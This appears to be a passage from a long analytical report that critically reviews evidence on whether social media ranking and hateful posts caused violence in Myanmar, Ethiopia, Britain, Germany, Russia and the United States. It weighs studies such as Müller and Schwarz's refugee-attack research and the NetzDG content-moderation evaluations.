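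The interviews and public records are convincing evidence that Facebook ignored warnings. A Myanmar activist raised hate speech with a senior company official in November 2012. A year later the journalist Aela Callan raised it at the company's headquarters in California, and in March 2014 the academic Matt Schissler described the dehumanising posts to six employees on a call. In June 2017, two months before the army's campaign, Rio told visiting staff that the reporting system was failing. They replied that reviews took six hours on average. She and her colleagues then tested the system and found that most reports were answered only after more than 48 hours or not at all.

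The leaked documents are good evidence that Facebook's ranking favoured harmful content in general. In a post from December 2019, an employee wrote that the software treated a comment as a sign of interest even when the commenter hated the item. The employee added that Facebook had experimented with removing the models that predicted what users would share, and that its metrics for misinformation and hate had improved. This experiment directly compared two ways of ranking, but it took place two years after the Rohingya fled, and Amnesty does not describe it as an experiment in Myanmar. A much-quoted figure, that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times users joined extremist groups, comes from a 2016 presentation about research on political groups in Germany.

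Amnesty's account of Myanmar before the violence relies more on what people remembered and inferred. An aid worker recalled that the angriest posts attracted the most reactions in 2017 and that calls for calm seemed to disappear. In 2014, activists had encouraged users to protest hateful posts by putting "flower speech" stickers on them. The activists came to believe that the software counted the stickers as engagement and spread the posts further. Their explanation fits what is known about engagement ranking, but they were judging from outside the company.

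Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar in 2016, also gave publishers a financial motive to attract readers, because it shared advertising revenue according to how many people clicked on and viewed their articles. Rio found that legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites replaced them, and many repeated anti-Rohingya stories because these drew readers. This suggests that the rewards for engagement changed what people wrote as well as what they saw, though the figures don't show how much of the change the programme caused.

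Amnesty argues that posts led to violence through more than persuasion. It says hateful posts became so common that users felt everyone in Myanmar agreed with them, which would be the norm route, and that the algorithms delivered incitement to the people most likely to act on it. Sidoti holds a similar view, but confirming it would require a record of who saw which posts and which of those people took part in attacks. The employee who wrote about viral content in 2019 was less certain, writing that "the honest answer is we don't know" what happens when a company brings viral posts to places where people already believe the worst about a vulnerable ethnic group.

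### The video by Wirathu

The clearest documented case of amplification in Myanmar concerns a video by U Wirathu, a nationalist monk known for preaching against Muslims. When a Facebook video ended, the software could automatically play another under the heading "Up Next", a feature the company called chaining. After someone reported Wirathu's video in 2020 for breaking the rules, Facebook found that over 70% of the video's views had come from chaining, even though the company had banned him two years earlier. Amnesty took the figure from an internal Facebook document dated 12 November 2020.

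If 70% of the views came from chaining, the video had about 3.3 times as many views as it received by other routes (100 ÷ 30). That figure overstates the amplification if some of the viewers who came through chaining would have found the video anyway, and may understate it if some went on to share it. Chaining was also a common way to watch videos of any kind in Myanmar. The same document attributes 40% of viewing time to it in one passage and 53% in another. The Wirathu video's share was therefore higher than usual, as far as views can be compared with viewing time, but much of it may reflect ordinary viewing habits.

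The case is weak evidence about the violence of 2017, because it occurred three years later and does not show how many people in Myanmar watched chained videos in 2017 or what the software chose for them. The case does make it more plausible that Facebook had promoted similar videos earlier, because the company was still recommending a banned preacher after years of criticism. But Wirathu had other ways to reach an audience in 2017, such as the mass gatherings in northern Rakhine where he preached that May and July. Even a count of views from 2017 would include some by people who let a video play without paying attention, and it would not show what viewers did afterwards.

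### Ethiopia: missing languages and a lawsuit

In November 2020 a two-year war broke out in northern Ethiopia between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region. Haugen told American legislators in 2021 that Facebook was "literally fanning ethnic violence" there. *Online speech and offline violence* (Stremlau, 2022) reports that the leaked files showed the company could review posts in only two of the more than fifty languages spoken in Ethiopia. Facebook had said that it removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified, but it estimated internally that it removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech. Stremlau thinks the share was probably even lower in Ethiopia.

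This evidence shows that Facebook left a great deal of hate speech online, but not that its feed gave the posts extra reach. A platform with a chronological feed and no Tigrinya-speaking moderators would have left such posts up too.

The accusation about ranking is now before a court in Kenya, where Facebook's moderation for the region was based. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, filed the case against Meta in December 2022. The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports their allegation that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts during the war. Abrham's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, was killed in 2021. According to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), his home address had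 been published before the killing.

If the family is right about the posts, Facebook may have helped the killers without persuading them of anything. The court would still have to consider whether the killers saw the posts, whether they saw them through the feed, and whether they could have found a well-known professor some other way.

So far the judges have decided only that Kenyan courts may hear the case, and they have not ruled on what caused the killings. On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's argument that the court had no jurisdiction. It also ruled that the questions were new and complex enough to need a panel of several judges, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The court referred the case to the Chief Justice to appoint the panel, and Meta asked for permission to appeal,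 as Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Ethiopian researchers and Katiba Institute lawsuit against Meta for alleged incitement* lists the April 2025 ruling as the current stage of the case.

Stremlau, who studies media and conflict in Africa, thinks commentators have overstated the effects of online speech. She and her colleagues searched for research from the previous ten years on communication technology and violence in Africa. Of more than 25,000 texts, only about a dozen met their criteria. Most of these were based on the assumption that the technology had great influence, and Stremlau's team found very little evidence of how it led to violence. This is a reason to distrust confident claims, but there is too little research to conclude that the effect is small.

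She also argues that people interpret what they hear rather than simply absorbing it. When Ethiopian radio broadcast opposition politicians before the 2005 election, many rural listeners cared less about the arguments than about the government's decision to allow them, and concluded that the government must be weak and would soon lose power. After decades of warlord radio, Somalis are practised at working out who is behind a message and why. The same post could therefore have different effects in two neighbouring countries.

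Stremlau also draws a lesson from Rwanda, where many people blamed a radio station for the 1994 genocide. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed participants and compared the timing of broadcasts and attacks. He concluded that radio alone could not explain why most of the violence began or why most perpetrators joined in, though it did incite a small number of people and reinforce what others were hearing elsewhere. Ethiopia also had powerful causes of violence besides Facebook, including a war between two armies and a long history of conflict between its peoples. In July 2021 the prime minister publicly compared the enemy to weeds and a cancer. Tigrayans also lived through long internet shutdowns, so hateful posts can have had little direct influence on people who were cut off, though soldiers from elsewhere may have read them before arriving.

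### Britain: the riots after Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Within hours, social media users claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat, and circulated an invented name for him. He was in fact born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and the police guarding it. Over the following week, rioters in other towns attacked mosques, shops and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

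Researchers were watching the platforms as this happened, so the evidence of amplification is more direct than for Myanmar in 2017. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism, found that X displayed the invented name among its trending topics and that TikTok offered it as a suggested search. Both features brought the rumour to people who might not have been looking for it. But accounts with large followings also spread it, and the institute's findings do not show how many rioters first saw it through a recommendation.

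The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Meta, TikTok, X and Google in an inquiry and published its report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, in July 2025. It concluded that the companies' business models encourage the spread of harmful falsehoods, and that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on the subject, would have made little difference to the riots even if fully in force. The committee treated misleading posts as one cause of the violence, but did not estimate how much rioting there would have been with a different feed.

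The timing of the riots suggests that the false claim about the attacker's identity was not the only motive. A judge allowed the press to name him on 1 August, but rioters attacked hotels in Rotherham and Tamworth three days later. They may not have heard or believed the correction, or the killings may have given them an occasion to act on older anger about immigration. The police inspectorate found in 2025 that the causes included deprivation, political decisions on asylum and falling trust in the police. It found no conclusive evidence that a particular group had planned the disorder.

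Wide circulation did not always lead to violence. A list of immigration lawyers and advice centres to target on 7 August spread on the messaging app Telegram, then on other platforms and in the news. Few rioters came, and thousands of people turned out to oppose them. By then the police had deployed in large numbers and the courts had begun to jail rioters.

### Responsibility and the amount of violence

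Amnesty judged Meta by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require a company to help remedy any abuse it has contributed to. Amnesty counts enabling, facilitating or encouraging someone else's abuse as a contribution, and a finding of contribution doesn't require an estimate of how much less abuse there would have been without the company. Ignored warnings matter a great deal under this standard because they show that the company could have foreseen the harm.

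Anyone using Myanmar to predict the effects of AI needs to know how much difference Facebook made. The army destroyed 392 villages. Whether it would have destroyed 380 or only 100 without Facebook, activists would have given the same warnings, and investigators would have found the same posts and the same shortage of moderators. Their evidence shows that people used Facebook to incite violence and that the company neglected the danger, but not how much of the destruction would have happened anyway.

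Investigators also choose cases where something terrible has happened. Stremlau describes abundant online hate speech in Somalia, where companies do little to restrain it, and the same is true of many places that are never investigated. Someone who looked only at Myanmar, Ethiopia and Southport would probably overestimate how often hateful posts are followed by an attack, just as a doctor who saw only patients with lung cancer would overestimate how often a cough means cancer.

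Facebook preserved data from the accounts it removed in Myanmar in 2018, and by August 2020 it had begun giving some of it to UN investigators. Such data might show how much of the audience for an army post in 2017 came from recommendations. To find out whether reaching more people led to more attacks, researchers would also need a natural experiment, which some have looked for in Myanmar and other countries.

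## Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

More than a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them and their housing became common. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the economists Müller and Schwarz (2019) tested whether Facebook had made these attacks more frequent. They posted a first version in December 2017, and a draft became famous in August 2018, when the New York Times reported on it. A journal published the final version in 2021.

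Müller and Schwarz argue that hatred of refugees has many sources, that Facebook helps it spread, and that a burst of hostile posts may lead some potential attackers to act. They do not claim that social media creates attacks "out of thin air".

### Comparing places and weeks

Two German organisations, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, keep a record of incidents aimed at refugees. From January 2015 to early 2017 they listed 3,335 incidents: 2,226 cases of damage to refugee homes, 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 arson attacks and 11 suspected cases. Nearly half of the entries came from the federal government's answers to an opposition party, and the rest from sources such as police reports and the press. Müller and Schwarz assigned each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks. There were 495,726 combinations of municipality and week, and an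 average of one incident per 149 combinations.

They also needed to know how much people in each municipality used Facebook, but the most local figures they could find were for Germany's 16 states. So they used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They identified 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the page, looked through their profiles by hand, and found a home town for 39,632. They measured local exposure as the number of these users per 10,000 inhabitants.

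To measure how heated the subject was each week, Müller and Schwarz counted the posts on the page that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee), wherever in Germany the writer lived. The average week had 84 such posts, the quietest had 2 and the busiest had 259. The count includes any posts that were friendly to refugees, but when they analysed the content, they found that the overwhelming majority agreed with the party.

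Attacks were more common in weeks with many refugee posts, and in places with many users of the page. Neither pattern is strong evidence that the posts caused attacks, since the same news could prompt both posts and attacks, and places with many AfD supporters may be more hostile to refugees anyway. Müller and Schwarz therefore tested whether attacks rose more in places with many users than in places with few when the number of posts went up.

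Suppose Town A has few users of the page and Town B has many. In a quiet week, Town A has 2 attacks and Town B has 3. In a week with many posts about refugees, Town A has 4 and Town B has 7. National news could explain a rise of 2 in both towns, which would take Town B from its usual 3 attacks to 5. The study would attribute the other 2 to the combination of many users and many posts.

The regression does this for all the places and weeks at once:

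attacks per asylum seeker = β × (page users per inhabitant × refugee posts that week) + controls + week effect + municipality effect + error

The week effect accounts for anything that raised or lowered attacks equally across the country that week, and the municipality effect accounts for anything that made a place more or less violent throughout the two years. The controls allow the link between posts and attacks to differ between places with, say, more or fewer immigrants or AfD voters. With these accounted for, β measures how much more strongly attacks in places with more users rise with the number of posts.

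In the 2019 version β is 0.369, after dividing the number of posts by 10,000. Müller and Schwarz illustrate its size with the cities of Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about 2.86 page users per 10,000 inhabitants, or one SD. A busy week (one SD above the average) has about 122.8 more refugee posts than a quiet one (one SD below). So the extra rise in attacks in the city with more users is

0.369 × 122.8 × 2.86 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.013

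Attacks per asylum seeker, the outcome, average 0.038 on the scale the study uses. The extra rise is therefore about a third of the average, and Müller and Schwarz put it at 35%. When they include all 29 control variables, β falls to 0.285, and the same calculation would give about 26%.

The 35% is a difference between two cities in how strongly attacks respond to a busy week, not the share of attacks that Facebook caused. The final version gives a smaller headline figure. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that the final version found one standard deviation more AfD page users to be associated with a 10% higher probability of an incident in a given week. This outcome is whether any incident happened at all, so the change from 35% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that the effect shrank between versions. The 10% is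 still the better figure to quote, because it comes from the version that passed the journal's review.

Some details support the idea that Facebook mattered. Once the regression includes the number of page users, attacks do not rise more in busy weeks in places with more AfD voters. The link holds for arson, assault and property damage, but Müller and Schwarz could not detect one for incidents at demonstrations. It is stronger where the average user of the page posted more or received more likes and comments. It is weaker in weeks when Germans were searching the web for Brexit, Donald Trump or the European football championship, perhaps because these drew attention away from refugees.

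Müller and Schwarz also repeated the analysis using posts on the same page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union instead of refugees, and found no clear link with attacks on refugees. This makes it less likely that the refugee posts simply reflect general anger on the far right. It does less to rule out the news as a cause of both the posts and the attacks, because a news story about refugees would lead to posts about refugees, not the European Union.

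### When the connection failed

The main weakness of this design is that people who comment on the AfD's page might live in places where bad news leads to more violence for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore used internet outages as a natural experiment. If Facebook helps turn hostile posts into attacks, the link between the two should weaken when people can't get online.

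They used two kinds of outage. To identify local internet outages, they took users' complaints from a German technology website and kept those that reported an outage of at least 24 hours. They counted an outage as severe if complaints per inhabitant were in the top quarter, which left 313 combinations of municipality and week. During these weeks, fewer people in the affected places posted or commented on the AfD's Facebook page, so not everyone switched to using Facebook on their phones.

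Attacks were about 70% below average during the severe outages, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. However, this result rests on few incidents. At the average rate of one incident per 149 combinations, the 313 combinations with severe outages would contain about two, so a 70% fall is roughly the difference between two incidents and fewer than one.

Müller and Schwarz checked whether chance could have produced the result by drawing 500 random sets of 313 imaginary outages. The real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the imaginary sets. They got similar results with a looser measure of outages that covers more than 1,200 combinations, but even these would contain only about eight incidents at the average rate.

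The size of the estimate is another reason for caution, and is probably less reliable than its direction. The term that measures how far an outage weakens the link is −2.037, more than five times the size of the link itself (0.369). Taken literally, this would mean that during an outage a busy week raises attacks less in places with many AfD users than in places with few. Müller and Schwarz suggest that the term is large because outages cut people off completely, but that would explain a link of zero better than a reversed one.

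The other kind of outage was a failure of Facebook itself, and Müller and Schwarz found press reports of eight large ones that affected the whole country. In the weeks with these outages, there were about 40% fewer attacks, and places with many AfD users no longer saw a noticeably larger rise in attacks than other places when there were more refugee posts. The outage term is −0.327 and the main effect is 0.398, so the outage term cancels most of the main effect.

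This test draws on more incidents, about 240 if the eight weeks each had the average of 30. But it covers only eight outages, and anything else unusual about those weeks could distort the result. In a check with 500 sets of imaginary outages, the real outages gave a stronger result than 95% of the imaginary sets. The study also treats the entire week as an outage week. If an outage lasted only a few hours, it is hard to see why the link should vanish for seven days.

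Other explanations for the internet result seem less likely. The fall was no larger where more homes had broadband, as it should have been if people were too busy repairing their connection to attack anyone. The result also holds for incidents recorded from police or government sources, which make up just over half of the total, so it seems less likely that victims or journalists failed to report attacks while they were offline.

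### The objections of Cowen and Thompson

The newspaper story said the study found that attacks increased by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average, and it gave the town of Altena as an example. Daring Fireball's *Research Suggests Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany* (2018) quotes the story as saying that the pattern held in big cities and small towns, and in liberal and far-right places. Nieman Lab (2018) reports that academics soon began arguing about both the study and how the newspaper had presented it.

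The economist Tyler Cowen criticized the draft in detail in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?*, which also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Both thought the study had not shown that Facebook caused attacks. Müller and Schwarz answered some of their objections in later versions, but not all.

Posts about refugees and attacks on them both peaked at the start of 2016. Thompson pointed out that this followed New Year's Eve in Cologne, when groups of men, including refugees, sexually assaulted many women. News of the assaults could have caused the posts and the attacks separately. The week effect in the regression addresses part of this objection by removing any rise that all places shared, but it can't remove a rise that was larger in some places because people there were already more hostile. The controls for voting and past neo-Nazi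 violence help, but they may miss the most hostile people, because someone who comments on a party's Facebook page is probably more committed than someone who only votes for it.

Müller and Schwarz wanted a measure of Facebook use unrelated to politics, so they chose activity on the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular in every region and class. They could find a home town for only 21,915 people active on the page, an average of fewer than five per municipality, and found nobody in more than a quarter of municipalities. Cowen objected that the whole result seemed to depend on assumptions about Nutella, and that the draft never showed the result without the Nutella measure. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) joked that the study might equally suggest that eating Nutella leads to violence. Müller and Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they would have used local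 figures on Facebook use if any had existed, and that no measure would be perfect.

The 2019 version addresses Cowen's complaint by using the AfD page for its main results and Nutella only as a check. The two measures give similar results, including during outages. The small number of Nutella users adds random error to the measure of Facebook use, but such error would normally make a real effect look smaller and would be unlikely to create a false one. Non-random errors are a more serious worry. They could arise, for example, if people who publicly like a brand's page tend to live in places that differ in some other way.

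Cowen noted that, besides the 50% figure, Müller and Schwarz had told the newspaper that the effect accounted for a tenth of all violence against refugees. He thought the paper should have begun with that. Both figures can be true. Suppose ten towns would each have had 10 attacks without Facebook. If heavy use adds 50% in two of them, those two have 15 each and the ten towns have 110 in total. Facebook then accounts for 10 of the 110 attacks, or about 9%, although attacks rose by half in the towns where people used it most.

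A tenth of 3,335 is about 330 incidents in two years. If the estimate is right, that is serious harm, but about nine in ten incidents would have happened anyway. Someone who read only the newspaper's sentence could easily have thought Facebook's role was much larger.

Cowen expected that if Facebook mattered, attacks would simply fall during internet outages, but he could not find such a fall in the draft. The 2019 version does report one, although it depends on very few incidents. Thompson complained that the draft had not tested at all whether the outage results were robust. The paper now tests this with imaginary outages and alternative definitions.

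Cowen also argued that if outages do reduce attacks, this is probably because people use Facebook to organise them, as they might once have used the telephone. He doubted that a few days without Facebook would make hatred fade, citing research showing that German towns with pogroms during the Black Death were more likely to see attacks on synagogues under the Nazis, six centuries later. Thompson made a similar point about filter bubbles, the idea that people come to see the world differently because they read only what agrees with them. This should happen slowly, and should not reverse within a week.

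The later versions do not refute this objection, and Müller and Schwarz have partly accepted it. *Everything goes against the German here!* (Schroeter 2022) lists four mechanisms they named in their 2020 version: social media might pass on information, persuade potential attackers that refugees are dangerous or undeserving, motivate people to act together, or inspire copycat attacks nearby. Only the second is persuasion. Persuasion could still matter if it had built up over months and the week's posts merely triggered the violence, but studying outages can't show this, because an outage interrupts only the last few days of what people have read.

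An outage might also delay attacks without preventing them. If an outage keeps four men from arranging an arson attack until the following week, the data show no attack for the week of the outage, even if the men burn the building later. The outage regressions compare weeks with and without an outage, so they don't distinguish cancelled attacks from postponed ones. To separate the two, a researcher would have to check whether attacks rose above their usual level after the connection returned.

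Thompson was suspicious because every check in the draft confirmed the main finding. He thinks researchers who push their data hard enough will always find a test that fails, which shows them where their result stops being true. Dean Eckles, a statistician at MIT, made the same criticism, according to Techdirt. The 2019 version contains some tests with no clear effect, such as the one on posts about other subjects, but the theory predicts no effect in those cases, so they make it more believable without showing its limits.

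### A law that made platforms delete hate

An outage removes everything on Facebook at once, hateful or not. A German law let researchers study what happens when platforms stay online but remove more of the hate. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in autumn 2017, and its penalties came into force in January 2018. It allowed fines of up to €50 million for social media companies with more than two million registered users in Germany if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's report. The European Union's Digital Services Act began to replace the law in February 2024, according to HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024).

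Jiménez Durán and his two co-authors first checked whether the law changed what people saw. Facebook does not let researchers collect posts from users' profiles, so they used Twitter. They gathered 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee and scored them with Google software that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41, and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8. After the law, refugee tweets by the most toxic quarter of users became about 19% less toxic compared with those of other users. The fall was about 5% for followers of the AfD. Twitter's archive contains only tweets that were not deleted, so some of the fall comes from deletion, and some may come from users who became more careful.

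To study violence, the researchers returned to the record of attacks on refugees, which lists 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019. They counted the incidents by municipality and quarter, and used the AfD's Facebook page to measure each place's exposure to hostile content before the law. If deleting hateful posts prevents attacks, attacks should have fallen most in the places with the most users of the page. They found that after the law, the number of incidents fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

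Attacks had followed similar trends in high- and low-exposure places before the law. The gap between them opened only afterwards and lasted two years. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that attacks were already falling faster in places with more AfD users. The inflow of refugees had also slowed in March 2016, well over a year before the law.

The AfD entered the national parliament in September 2017, only weeks before the law took effect, so the party's success might explain the fall in attacks instead. The researchers reply that attacks did not fall faster in places with many AfD voters and, if anything, fell less there. Another event could explain the result only if it reduced attacks where the party had many Facebook users but not where it had many voters. That would be unusual but possible. For instance, the party's success might have given its most active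 online supporters something else to do.

The 1% figure is less certain than it appears because of how the researchers measured attacks. They used the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of incidents, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. They then interpreted a fall of roughly 0.01 in this measure as a 1% fall in incidents. That is accurate only when the counts are large, and most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. Before the law, the transformed outcome averaged 0.12, and the researchers' preferred estimate, a fall of 0.009, is between 7% and 8% of that.

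However, a larger effect would be harder to believe. Müller and Schwarz's final version put the entire effect of one standard deviation of exposure at 10%, so the law would have had to remove most of that effect. Yet the law made AfD followers' tweets about refugees only 5% less toxic.

### The estimate of 250 fewer crimes

The comparison between municipalities leaves out any effect that was the same everywhere, so it can't show how many attacks the law prevented in total. To estimate the total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of 21 other countries, because no single country resembles Germany closely enough. The synthetic rate of hate crime closely followed the real German rate from 2009 until the law. After the law, the real rate was lower than the synthetic one by an average of 0.03 crimes per 10,000 inhabitants a year. In a country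 of about 83 million people, that is about 250 fewer hate crimes a year, including crimes against people who are not refugees.

The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other countries as if it had passed such a law, and few showed a fall as striking as Germany's (p = 0.045). The same method showed no clear change in homicides, which the law should not have affected. But Lithuania, which has a much smaller population and a very different experience of refugees, makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany. The researchers report that the result holds when Lithuania is left out. Countries also differ greatly in how their police define and record hate crime, and the comparison covers only three years after the law. The comparison agrees with the evidence from municipalities about the direction of the effect, but the figure of 250 is a rough estimate.

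### Organising attacks or changing minds

If the law did reduce attacks, it could have done so in several ways. The researchers tested whether it made attacks harder to organise and whether it made people less hostile to refugees.

To test the organising explanation, they read the descriptions of the incidents and noted how many people took part. The fall was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person, as the explanation predicts. Someone attacking alone doesn't need Facebook to find company, but a group has to form somehow, and hateful posts with approving comments show people who else might be willing to join. The final version of Müller and Schwarz's study also found a stronger effect on attacks by several people, and work on a Russian social network is consistent with this.

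The evidence that the law had a special effect on group attacks is weaker than "twice as large" suggests. The researchers could establish the number of attackers for only 9% of the incidents, or about 900. Among these, group attacks were more common than lone ones before the law. With so few incidents per municipality, the estimates are closer to changes in the number of attacks than to percentages. If the law had prevented a tenth of 20 group attacks and a tenth of 10 lone ones, it would have prevented twice as many group attacks without having any special effect on groups. The published averages are too heavily rounded to rule this out.

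To test whether the law worked by changing attitudes, the researchers used a large German survey in which the same people answered the same questions in 2016 and 2018. The questions included whether refugees were good for the economy, for the country's culture and for the respondent's own area. If the law had reduced hostility, people who used social media at least once a week should have become more positive compared with those who did not. Instead, on an index from 0 to 1, their average fell by 0.008 relative to the others, a change small enough to be due to chance.

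The survey included more than 18,000 people, so this result is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.020 to +0.004, so any improvement in the average user's attitudes was probably very small. The result is less precise for the roughly 1,300 AfD supporters. Their interval runs from about −0.035 to +0.031, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

Attacks seem to have fallen while ordinary people's opinions of refugees stayed the same. This counts against the broad version of the persuasion route, because a change in average opinion is unlikely to explain the fall. But if the law stopped a few dozen men from becoming more extreme, the survey could have missed it. The survey also began when the refugee crisis was already well under way, and people whom Facebook had turned against refugees in 2015 wouldn't necessarily change their minds again because some posts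 disappeared.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues mention that the law could also have changed users' ideas of how acceptable others found toxic content. The survey asked people for their own views of refugees, so it can't show whether they had changed their minds about what their neighbours would tolerate. Such a change could also help explain the difference between group and lone attacks, since people who act in groups probably care more about what others will accept.

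Coordination is therefore the best supported of the four explanations, but it isn't firmly established. Müller and Schwarz (2025) also lean toward it in their summary of their German research, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, where they describe the law as disrupting the channels that turn hatred into violence. They also suggest that language models could soften the wording of hateful posts, which might distort public debate less than deleting them.

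### Why the studies do not test the ranking

Neither study compares one way of ordering posts on Facebook with another. An outage, even one that affects only Facebook, removes groups and private messages along with the ranked feed, so a fall in attacks during an outage supports a claim about access to Facebook but not one about its algorithm.

The measure of hostile content has a similar limitation. Müller and Schwarz counted how many refugee posts people wrote on the AfD's page, not how many people saw them. They explain that ordinary users' posts were visible to anyone who visited the page but did not automatically appear in other users' feeds, while the party's own messages did reach its followers' feeds. A week with many posts therefore suggests that the subject was heated, but doesn't show that Facebook's software was promoting it. Similarly, *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and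 Schwarz, 2023) relates hate crimes in the United States to how many people in a county used Twitter, which doesn't show that Twitter's software was promoting hostile content.

The law comes a little closer to testing the effect of ranking, because it changed what was on the platforms while people went on using them. Companies may have adjusted their ranking to show Germans less hate, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge. But the law required them to remove illegal posts, and there was no period when only the ranking or only the deletions changed. A platform that showed every post in chronological order would have faced the same fines, and deleting a post would have hidden it just as completely.

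## Comparing places with more and less exposure to social media and radio

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that hostile posts in Germany might have changed when attacks happened but not how many there were. In their own study, revised in 2024, they compared Russian cities over nine years. Other researchers have compared places in the United States and Myanmar by their exposure to social media, and places in Rwanda by their exposure to radio.

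Places with many users of a social network tend to differ from other places in age, income and size, so the researchers looked for chance factors that gave some places more exposure than others.

### Accidents of early adoption

In October 2006 Pavel Durov, a student at Saint Petersburg State University, launched VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network much like Facebook. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students. They drew in friends and relatives from their home cities. Because people join networks that their friends already use, cities with a few early users stayed ahead in VK use for years. By 2011 VK had 55 million users in Russia, while Facebook had 6 million.

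Suppose City A and City B are alike and usually send ten students a year to the university. By chance, City A sends fourteen in Durov's year and City B sends six. VK then spreads faster in City A, for a reason unrelated to how its residents feel about minorities. Economists call this kind of chance difference an instrument. Cities that send many students to a leading university may be unusual, so Bursztyn and colleagues also accounted for how many students each city sent several years before or after Durov. Of these student numbers, only the one for Durov's own cohort predicted how many people later used VK.

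The researchers studied 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. They took hate crime data from the SOVA Center, a Moscow organisation that tracks murders, assaults and death threats. They measured each city's hostility before VK existed by its 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party that won 9.2% nationally.

In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users raised the number of hate crimes by 21.7%, but VK had no detectable effect where Rodina had done worst. Bursztyn and colleagues also found no consistent effect for the average city, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

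Twitter got an early boost at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. The company put up screens showing tweets in the hallways and let people sign up by text message, and the number of tweets per day tripled from about 20,000 to 60,000. In their American study, Müller and Schwarz compared the home counties of people who followed the festival's account and had joined Twitter that month with the home counties of followers who had joined in 2006. The two groups of counties were similar in income, education, politics and almost everything else the researchers checked, but only the March 2007 sign-ups predicted how many people used Twitter in 2015.

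Hate crimes against Muslims roughly doubled across the country around the time Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in June 2015. Müller and Schwarz found that a county's increase was 32% larger for each additional standard deviation of Twitter use. Before the campaign, hate crimes had followed the same trend in counties with and without the festival's new users. Followers of other festivals, such as Coachella and Burning Man, did not predict a rise in these hate crimes, and the festival's new users did not predict a rise in car theft or other property crimes.

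*A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis and obtained the same 32%. The link was weaker when counties with more people counted for more, and stronger in urban areas. The replication confirms the calculation but can't confirm the assumption behind it, that the festival-goers' home counties had no other reason to become more violent in 2015.

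The 32% also corresponds to a very large difference in Twitter use. One SD is 1.76 on Müller and Schwarz's logarithmic scale, or nearly six times as many users (e^1.76 ≈ 5.8). It is this large partly because some counties have far more residents than others. For 10% more Twitter users, the same estimate implies an increase only about 1.5% larger. The Russian estimate for the most nationalist cities is more than ten times that.

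The two countries and platforms differ in many ways, and the Russian estimate is also less reliable. Economists use the F-statistic to measure how well an instrument predicts exposure, and commonly want it to be at least 10. It is between 57 and 98 in the American county study, but 6.4 in the Russian analysis of hate crimes and nationalism. Bursztyn and colleagues used a method that allows for weak instruments, and it gives a wide range for the 21.7% figure, from about 5% to 47%.

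They also looked for the same pattern in 2004–2006, before VK existed, and found no sign of it. But SOVA's records for those years are incomplete and include only about 34 victims in the cities studied, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

Neither study shows whether social media raised the national total. In the Russian cities, recorded hate crimes fell from 152 in 2007 to 33 in 2015, while VK was growing quickly. VK could still have increased violence if the fall would have been steeper without it, so the national figures alone are not good evidence that social media made Russians more peaceful.

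Social media might also have made crimes more visible without making them more common. Bursztyn and colleagues reasoned that this effect would be largest in small cities with few journalists, but their estimates grew when they left out small cities. In the United States, a national survey suggests that victims of hate crimes became slightly less likely to go to the police after 2015. Neither check is conclusive, because both could miss a local change in reporting.

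### Groups in Russia, lone attackers in America

The Russian results are stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped hostile people find one another. VK also seems to have increased ethnic hate crimes by lone attackers in the most nationalist cities, so Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that both coordination and persuasion contributed. But a lone attacker could have held the same views for years and acted after reading about an opportunity.

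In the United States, by contrast, the whole effect came from crimes by single attackers. Müller and Schwarz think coordination is an unlikely explanation there, and point out that Twitter is not an obvious place to plan a hate crime. They suggest that Twitter triggered and amplified hatred people already felt.

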